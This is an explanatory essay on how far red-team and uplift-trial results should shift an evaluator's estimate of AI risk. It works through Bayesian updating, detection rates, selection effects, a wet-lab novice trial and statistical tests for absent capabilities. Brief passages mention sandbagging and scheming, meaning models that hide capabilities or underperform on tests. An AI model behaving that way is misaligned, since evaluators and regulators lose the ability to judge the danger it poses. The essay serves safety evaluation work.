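# How far early red-team results should move an evaluator's prior estimate of AI risk

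## The evaluator's problem and the arithmetic of updating

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines red-teaming as a systematic search, by dedicated people or teams, for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. Red-teamers play the part of an attacker. Developers and outside evaluators red-team a new AI model before release, largely to find out whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. They usually start with some expectation, drawn from earlier models or expert forecasts. Someone then has to decide how far a few test results should change that expectation.

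Suppose a model is four weeks from release, and a forecast made before any testing gives a 20% chance that it can guide a person with ordinary laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen. A small team of specialists then runs one short campaign to get that help from the model and fails. This result should lower the 20% estimate, but not to zero. The developer would like to conclude that the danger is gone, while a wary regulator might keep the estimate at 20% on the grounds that one short campaign proves nothing. Both would be wrong, and a few lines of arithmetic show how far the estimate should fall.

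The 20% is the evaluator's prior estimate, the probability or rate they assign to a danger before seeing the new test results. The campaign ended in a null result, meaning that the dangerous capability or behaviour did not appear. How much a null result means depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) asks developers to elicit at least as well as the people who might misuse the model. Its examples include giving the model more computing time per answer, extra software, tools and further training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares that standard with what developers report. One practice it records is "pass@5" scoring, under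 which a model gets five attempts at a task and a single success counts. The same model can fail with one attempt and pass with five, so a null result is always relative to the testers' level of effort.

A red-team result also belongs to a particular checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training. Developers save many checkpoints, and according to the Code, one model may also exist in versions with different tools or safeguards. The checkpoint that the red team attacked may not be the one the developer releases. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes compulsory waiting periods in which developers would file a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor, so that nobody can later dispute which version was tested.

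### What a model can do, how often it does it, and what harm follows

"How dangerous is this model?" runs together three quantities that a red-team result bears on very differently.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition of capability, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". It also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on some occasion). A red team observes only performance. When the model in the example gives no useful help, it may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge and refuse, or the testers may have asked badly. It may also be sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability on a test.

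Frequency is how often the model does the thing in use. It depends partly on propensity, or what a system tends to do, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contrasts with what it can do. It also depends on how many users ask for something harmful and how hard they push. Even small rates matter at scale. A harmful answer that turns up once in 100,000 conversations will turn up about a hundred times a day in a service that handles ten million a day. One confirmed instance establishes capability but leaves the rate almost unknown. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, separates the two for this reason. A finding that testers can reproduce shows that the model is capable of the output, and no number of clean results could have ruled out that some method of elicitation would work.

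An evaluator should combine a forecast with a test result only if both concern the same claim. If "can guide a person through making a pathogen" means "could do so under some conceivable elicitation, however elaborate", a short campaign can barely test the claim. If it means "could do so for a capable and persistent user with a few weeks to spend", a good campaign has a fair chance of exposing the capability. This example uses the second, narrower reading.

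*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often someone sets off a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the resulting damage. For cyberattacks, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each tactic succeeds, and the damage per successful attack. The AI model's capability affects the calculation at several points but does not determine the risk alone. The paper criticizes AI companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds on capability, which is a source of risk, without measuring the risk itself.

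A similar separation appears in work on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit by an AI system of goals its developers did not intend. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) multiply the probability that a system can scheme, the probability that it will if it can, and the probability of an unacceptable outcome if it does. With invented figures of 20%, 10% and 5%, the product is one in 1,000. A null result on a capability test that cuts the 20% to 9% lowers the product to about one in 2,200, provided the other two figures stay the same. The second figure may rise, however. If some capable systems hide what they can do, they are the most likely to go unnoticed in a capability test, so the share inclined to scheme is higher among the capable systems that pass. Balesni and colleagues offer the product as a way to organise an argument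 and warn that actual numbers from current methods would very likely be miscalibrated.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise calls for tests of both propensity and capability, since capability tests alone cannot show how likely harm is. The worked example below concerns only capability, so both the 20% and the answer are probabilities that the model can do something.

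### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25 (one to four). In the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, a teaching text, the rule reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

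Posterior odds are the odds after the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if it is not. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of danger, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a campaign like this one finds the capability 60% of the time when a model has it, and never reports it when a model lacks it. The campaign then returns a null result for 40% of capable models and for all incapable ones, so the likelihood ratio of a null result is 0.40 / 1.00, or 0.4. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 0.4 gives posterior odds of 0.10, which correspond to a probability of 0.10 / 1.10, or about 9%.

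Counting models gives the same answer without odds. Among a hundred models that each have a 20% forecast, twenty would have the dangerous capability and eighty would not. The red team would catch twelve of the twenty and miss eight, so it would report 88 null results. Eight of those, or about 9%, would be for models that have the capability.

The count also explains why the drop is no larger. Before the campaign began, the evaluator could already expect a null result with 88% probability, so getting one could not change the estimate much. The other 12% was the chance of a discovery that would have raised the estimate from 20% to certainty. A campaign of this kind will usually lower the estimate somewhat and occasionally raise it a great deal. Averaged over both outcomes, the estimate after the test equals the estimate before it, so an evaluator who expects testing to be reassuring on average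 has made a mistake.

Medicine has long used the same arithmetic. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives the likelihood ratio of a negative test as (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. The ratio runs from 0, where a negative test excludes the disease, to 1, where it has no diagnostic value. The campaign in the example has a ratio of 0.4. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, current AI tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability, which is in effect a judgement that none of them has a ratio of 0.

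Red teams can also raise false alarms. For example, a grader might accept a laboratory protocol that reads well but would fail in the lab. If that happened with 10% of incapable models, a null result would mean almost the same as it would without false alarms, leaving the estimate at 10% instead of 9%. A positive result would be much weaker evidence, raising the estimate to 60% instead of 100%.

### What decides the size of the move

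How far the evaluator should move from 20% depends on how firm the prior estimate is, how well the campaign distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones, and how the result was selected for reporting. The table below shows the effect of varying the prior estimate and the detection rate, with no false alarms assumed, as before.

| Prior estimate | After a null result, if the campaign detects 20% of capable models | If it detects 60% | If it detects 90% |
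|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 9% |

Two evaluators can hold the same 20% estimate with different firmness. One may have taken it from forecasters with a long record of accuracy, while the other guessed. For a single yes-or-no question, the rule moves both to 9%. But the one who guessed might as easily have written 5% or 50%, which would have led to 2% or 29% (middle column). If the release decision would change somewhere in that range, it depends more on the guess than on the test. When the unknown is a rate instead of a yes or no, firmness also determines how strongly to pull a small sample's result toward the forecast, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage.

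Discrimination is the input for which evaluators most often have no number. The example assumed the 60%, but in practice, Kaur points out, a laboratory can learn its detection rate only by running the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Laboratories routinely build such models, but by Kaur's account almost none publish the rate at which their procedure detects them. Without that rate, nobody can tell which column of the table applies, and for a prior estimate of 20% the columns range from 17% down to 2%. A high success rate does not by itself show discrimination, because some attacks draw harmful-looking output from nearly every model. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, its failure has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

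Selection is the easiest of the three to overlook because it leaves no trace in the result. Suppose the developer ran three independent campaigns, each with the 60% detection rate, and reported only that "the red team found nothing". If all three found nothing, a capable model had only a 6.4% chance of producing that record, and the estimate falls to under 2%. If the developer would have reported any campaign that found nothing and withheld the others, a capable model had a 78% chance of yielding at least one such campaign, and the estimate falls only to 16%. An evaluator who doesn't know about the other campaigns will wrongly compute 9% in both cases. The same problem arises when a developer tests several checkpoints and presents the one with the cleanest record, because that checkpoint's true behaviour will tend to be worse than its score (the winner's curse).

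### Why early samples are small

More testing would narrow most of these gaps, but evaluators can seldom do much before release, most obviously because they lack time. The EU's Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. That is four weeks, so in the example a single evaluation of that length would take up the whole period before launch. In practice, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public did. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that they have mostly worked through external interfaces, without seeing the developer's internal systems.

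Expert time is scarce as well. The Code's indicative qualifications for an evaluation team include a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. Under the Code, teams should also have enough computing power to repeat long runs and enough engineers to catch software faults that would lower a model's score. Tests that involve weapons cost even more. The *International AI Safety Report* describes comprehensive studies of that kind as rare, expensive and legally constrained.

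In September 2026 frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, though Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the step but judged it short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had pledged. Longer access should allow more trials, but perhaps not enough, because, as annawang observes, more capable models show problems that are harder to find in a short period, such as those that appear only over long tasks or among many copies working together. The proposed waiting period therefore starts at ten days and could grow to ninety.

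A red-team campaign with many prompts can still be a small sample. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the prompts are neither independent nor alike. A second trial would require starting over with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. The specialists in the example therefore give the evaluator a sample of one, however long they worked.

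## Where prior estimates come from and how forecasters revised them after a trial

After a single trial, much of the revised estimate still comes from the prior. An evaluator who starts at 20% therefore needs to know what that figure is based on and how accurate similar forecasts have been.

### Trends, surveys and risk models

The easiest prior to form comes from earlier models. If each recent model scored higher than the last on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), an evaluator can extend the trend to the next one. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes two mistakes that made such extrapolations too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old and new trends, and the faster trend continued. Todd also underestimated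 how scores multiply. A rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Three more doublings take a score from 4% to 32%, while adding two points each time would take it to only 10%.

A benchmark also stops being useful once nearly every model solves its tasks. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative. Recent gains have come mainly on some harder tasks that still distinguish between models, so a trend line for biological danger should be based on those.

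A trend predicts a score rather than a probability of harm, so evaluators ask people to estimate that probability. The largest survey on biological risk is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). It covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028.

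The survey then asked how that figure would change in thirteen scenarios about what AI could do. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. In that scenario, it fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

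These conditional forecasts are valuable because forecasters commit in advance to how much a test result should count. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% implies a likelihood ratio of about 5. AI may also make such forecasts cheap. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, for which a team of superforecasters would charge thousands of dollars and take weeks. But Alexander lists conditional questions among those that researchers have yet to show AI can forecast well.

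Quantitative risk models break the judgement into smaller pieces. Murray and colleagues calculate cyber risk by multiplying attackers, attempts, success rates and damage, and they use benchmark scores to estimate how AI changes each factor. For each factor, they pick about five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty. They ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest a model can solve, and to estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a step such as writing the malicious software. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them. Joining the answers gives a curve from benchmark score to success rate, which evaluators can use to estimate the success rate for a new model without another survey.

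A Bayesian network combines the experts' estimates. It is a diagram of events joined by arrows, in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. If an attack needs two steps with success rates of 50% and 40%, the network multiplies them to get 20%. If either step would be enough and the two are independent, it multiplies the failure rates and subtracts the result from one, which gives 70%. A computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the final figure is.

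Murray and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. They rely on experts to link capability to risk because they consider a direct mapping infeasible, and they accept that benchmark tasks match the steps of a real attack only imperfectly. Dividing an attack into finer steps makes each question easier to answer but leaves out routes that nobody listed. Experts may also picture different attacks, so that their combined figure describes no coherent attack. The model treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people. It probably understates the total where rare events cause most of the damage. As a check, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but it cannot show that the remaining figures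 match real attacks, for which data are scarce.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Most participants in the 2025 survey thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched that team as of April 2025. An evaluator who relied on the survey's dates would have had a low prior for a capability that already existed.

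The panel's conditional forecast implied that this discovery should raise the risk to about 1.5%. Yet when the institute later put a similar question to 77 forecasters, the median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The two groups were different, and some forecasters may have thought AI companies had improved their safeguards in the meantime. Experts imagining an early success on the virology test may also have assumed much faster progress in everything else. A conditional forecast is an uncertain guide to what forecasters will believe once the condition comes true.

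The error on the virology test fits a wider pattern. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found nearly all of them too low. Superforecasters and the general public missed by the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast, which was higher than most, had models reaching 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

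Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted very rapid progress towards superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%. Progress was still fast, and anyone who took the scenario as a prior would have been wrong by much less than the researchers who said 2054.

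Forecasts of AI's effects outside tests have a mixed record. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large change in national output or employment by now, and they slightly underestimated the share of work tasks that people do with AI. But in a large biology experiment, AI helped people much less than forecasters had predicted, even though the same forecasters had underestimated its knowledge of viruses.

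### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. All received four hours of training in how to use AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 with the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

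Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that cannot replicate on its own. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

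For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they came in. The median forecast was that 12% of the group with only the internet and 27% of the group with AI would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% (five of 76 people) and 5.2% (four of 77).

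The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. The superforecasters were the most accurate group on this trial, although they had been among the least accurate on AI progress in general. A habit of predicting less change than other people do would produce both results. Parry and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions about who forecasts best from one noisy comparison.

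Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The trial was more informative than that interval suggests. If 27% of novices with AI could complete the tasks, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million, so bad luck can't plausibly explain why so few succeeded. The forecasters may still have been right about how much AI multiplies a novice's small chance of success, because their forecasts of 27% with AI and 12% without imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the interval. But those forecasts also imply a gain of 15 percentage points. A standard 95% interval calculated from the counts runs from about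 ten points worse to seven points better, which excludes a gain of that size.

On the individual tasks the AI group did slightly better overall. The success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes with a pipette | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
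| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often and finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of significance in the full sample (P = 0.059), but was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% in the AI group against 63%). This is weak evidence, because it is one significant result among several comparisons and excludes the people who dropped out. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them. This is more persuasive, though the steps are not independent, since a participant who fails early in a task doesn't reach the later steps.

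With only nine successes on the main measure, one or two lucky participants could swing the result, so Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks at once. The model estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls every estimate toward the average across tasks (a form of shrinkage), and it allows for differences in participants' skill. For the core sequence it gives a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped at all. For a typical similar task outside the trial, the ratio is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The core-sequence estimate moves from slightly harmful to slightly helpful because the model also uses results from tasks where more people succeeded. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it is less trustworthy than one planned beforehand, but several alternative models gave broadly similar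 pooled estimates.

The trial was also too small because its planners relied on a poor prior. They assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and at those rates about 75 people in each group would have been enough. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had a staff member on the trial, concluded that experiments on this scale cannot precede every release, because four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. It proposes running them perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmark tests still predict anything. This would suit only releases that a developer can partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards on a model it still hosts. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of building a leading biology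 benchmark. Staffing was harder, since the work took a team of four more than a year. METR also warns that such a trial measures a model together with its users, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. People with more practice, or with software later built around a model, might get more out of it.

### Why the AI did not help

An evaluator who wants to apply this result to a newer model needs to know why the AI group did no better. If novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice at the bench, then improving the written advice would change little, and the low success rate would carry over to later models. If the models gave bad advice, the result would become less relevant as models improved.

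Hong and colleagues reported that participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques. They also reported that the models made frequent mistakes about which sequences and materials to use for assembling DNA.

SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks and reported their findings in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). In the original data, 60 people in the AI group had requested materials for the DNA task, 56 of them had requested the right ones, and only 12 had succeeded. These figures suggested that nearly everyone had planned correctly and most had then failed at the lab work. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered several DNA fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In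 their final attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used the right fragments with the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of those did, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original coding.

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper estimate, because those who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful. If all 60 had started with the right fragments and method and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the AI group. The 2026 models the team examined no longer make the consequential mistakes it found, and they handle badly written questions better. Much of the null result on the DNA task may therefore have been due to the limitations of the mid-2025 models.

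*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a separate SecureBio essay by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), argues more generally that lab inexperience is a poor defence, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. However, fewer than one in five in either group produced the virus. Wrong DNA fragments cannot explain this low rate, because participants received the DNA for that task ready-made.

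A second experiment with models of the same generation had a very different outcome. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices could have gotten more from them. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few came across benchmark questions posted online, but neither problem seems likely to account for a fourfold difference.

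An evaluator who saw only the computer study would raise their estimate of danger, and one who saw only the laboratory trial would lower it. The two results are compatible if AI supplies knowledge that novices cannot yet turn into a finished product. But 27 people with AI chose the wrong DNA fragments in the laboratory trial, even though that choice could be worked out on a computer. They had to decide what to ask, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave their participants a question with a definite answer. An evaluator who bases a prior on benchmark scores assumes that novices will know what to ask.

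### How 65 forecasters revised their estimates

Parry and colleagues surveyed the 77 forecasters again three months after the first survey, and 65 responded. By then, they knew the results of the trial and had seen one another's forecasts. They again estimated the probability that, in 2028, a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately responded similarly, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

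By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio implied by a revision is the new odds divided by the old odds. The odds for the forecasters' median estimate fell from 0.00301 to 0.00200, which implies a ratio of about 0.67. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with 2026 models, in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate given that result was 0.7%, which implies a ratio of about 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, where a doubling and a halving are equal steps, this upward revision is about twice as large as the downward revision they made after the actual trial.

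These ratios describe the group but fit individuals badly. If the 65 forecasters are ranked from the largest cut to the largest rise, the person in the middle is among the 30 who did not change their estimate. The median likelihood ratio was therefore exactly 1, even though the median estimate fell by a third. This can happen because the median estimate depends only on the middle value. For example, if five forecasters start at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 1%, and only the one at 0.3% revises, dropping by a factor of three to 0.1%, the median falls to 0.2%.

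The small size of the figures adds to the uncertainty. If Parry and colleagues rounded the two medians to one decimal place, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 0.43 and 1. According to a footnote, a difference of the same size, 0.3% against 0.2%, comes from whether a starting median covers the 65 people who returned or all 77. The trial was also not the only influence on the revisions, since three months had passed and the forecasters had read one another's numbers. Some of the nine who raised their estimates may have been moving toward the group, while others may have expected even fewer successes than the trial produced.

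The forecasters also started far apart. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A developer's choice of which forecaster to believe would therefore affect the final estimate far more than the trial's likelihood ratio of 0.67. The range was much narrower in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to both the results and the exchange of forecasts, so the narrower range doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate.

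### Whether so small a move was right

The forecasters had expected about five times as many successes in the AI group as there were, and 30 of them did not change their risk estimate at all. There are good reasons to change an estimate only slightly after such a result, even though doing so can look stubborn.

An experiment on novices has little bearing on much of the risk of a human-caused outbreak, which could also begin with a laboratory accident or a skilled attacker. If novices with AI accounted for a third of the original 0.3%, then lowering the estimate to 0.2% would mean assuming that they no longer pose any risk. The trial was more relevant to how many novices could complete a full virus-rescue protocol, and the forecasters cut those estimates by notably more than their estimates of an outbreak.

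The counts are also weaker evidence about AI's effect than the surprise suggests. Given nine successes in all, the probability that exactly four were in the AI group is about 25% if AI makes no difference and about 10.5% if it doubles a novice's odds, a likelihood ratio of 0.42. Suppose an evaluator initially gave each possibility a 50% chance, and put the outbreak risk at 0.4% if AI doubles the odds and 0.2% if it does nothing, for an average of 0.3%. After the trial, the probability of a doubling falls to 30% and the average risk to 0.26%. With these invented but reasonable figures, the median forecaster's drop to 0.2% was, if anything, too large.

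Another reason is that the trial used models from mid-2025, while the question was about 2028. The forecasters expected the AI group's success rate to be 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those figures now look low, at least for the DNA task, given what Rodriguez and colleagues found about newer models.

Some forecasters should have revised their estimates further. A virologist who based an outbreak estimate mainly on the expectation that 40% of novices would succeed with AI had lost the main reason for that estimate. The published figures do not show whether such people were among the 26 who lowered their estimates or the 30 who left them unchanged.

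An evaluator asking a narrower question should also move further than the median forecaster did. The claim behind the 20% estimate, that a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, is much closer to what Active Site tested than an outbreak in 2028 is. The result is real evidence against that claim for the models used in the trial, although the participants were novices and the claim concerns people with ordinary laboratory training. For a model released in late 2026, the evidence about AI advice is out of date, but the internet group's 6.6% is still useful. METR counts this baseline among the trial's main benefits, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided, and evaluators will need it in the next trial to judge how much a newer model adds.

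## What a handful of test results can and cannot show

The Active Site trial involved 153 people over eight weeks. Red-teaming before a release usually produces much less evidence, for instance 30 failed attempts to get a dangerous answer out of a model. If the model hid nothing and the developer reported every attempt, an evaluator can calculate how high the true success rate might still be and how far the result should lower the prior estimate.

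### The highest rate a clean run allows

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each independent attempt, it gets through n attempts without one with probability (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 5%, 30 attempts would all be clean about 21% of the time, so a clean run hardly counts against that rate. At 10% they would all be clean only 4% of the time. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5% and solve for p:

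**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n**

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Winkler, Smith and Fryback trace this "rule of three" to medical and statistical papers of the early 1980s in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). For 0 in 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula 9.5%. For 0 in 520, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

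A model with a rate above the 95% confidence bound would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on the prior estimate, so it need not be 95%.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate, not a best guess. Winkler and colleagues discuss a contrast agent, a substance given before a scan, that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. If doctors try a new agent on 167 patients and see no reactions, the rule allows a rate of up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. Nobody would conclude from this result that the new agent is twelve times as dangerous. Nor is the result a sign that the new agent is safer, since the old one would have had about a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients.

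### Concluding that a capability is absent

A developer who says that a model "cannot" do something is claiming more than that nobody has seen the model do it. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set out a test for such claims. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold, p0, and presumes that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at least that often. The evaluator rejects this presumption only if the test results would be improbable if the model succeeded at a rate of p0. Most statistical tests instead presume that there is no effect until the data show one.

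When every trial is clean, *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the p-value as (1 − p0)^n, where p0 is the threshold failure rate and n is the number of trials. This is the probability that a model exactly at the threshold would produce the clean record. With a threshold of 10%, 20 clean trials give a p-value of 12%, and 29 give one just under 5%. An evaluator who runs only 20 trials therefore cannot conclude at the usual 5% level that the failure rate is below 10%, even if all of them are clean.

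Even 29 trials make a poor test. A model with a true rate of 5%, half the threshold, would get through all of them cleanly only 23% of the time, so the test would usually fail to clear a model that should be cleared. The chance of correctly clearing such a model is the test's power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive power curves for their test and for a sequential version that can stop early. Applying these tools to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. The capabilities may still have been absent, but there were too few trials to support that conclusion.

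Evaluators also test for many capabilities at once. If a model is exactly at the threshold on ten of them, and ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance that at least one does is 40%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two in the ICML paper, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the ten must meet a 0.5% standard. For a threshold of 1%, this raises the number of clean trials needed per capability from 299 to 528. The other correction, due to Simes, sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. It is less strict, but in its basic form it supports only the conclusion that at least one of the ten rates is below the threshold, which is too weak to satisfy most regulators.

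The need for a correction depends on the claim. If the developer claims only that the model lacks all ten capabilities, each test can stay at 5%. If that claim is false, the model has at least one of the capabilities, and the test for that capability would miss it at most 5% of the time. The correction matters when the developer rules out capabilities one by one and wants few errors across the whole list.

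*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. The warning concerns studies of how much AI helps people do harm, in which a significant result is a sign of danger, so a stricter standard makes danger harder to declare. This does not contradict using a strict standard in a test for the absence of danger, where it makes safety harder to declare. For results that are not significant, the paper recommends testing whether the effect lies within limits fixed in advance, which puts the burden of proof back on the claim of safety.

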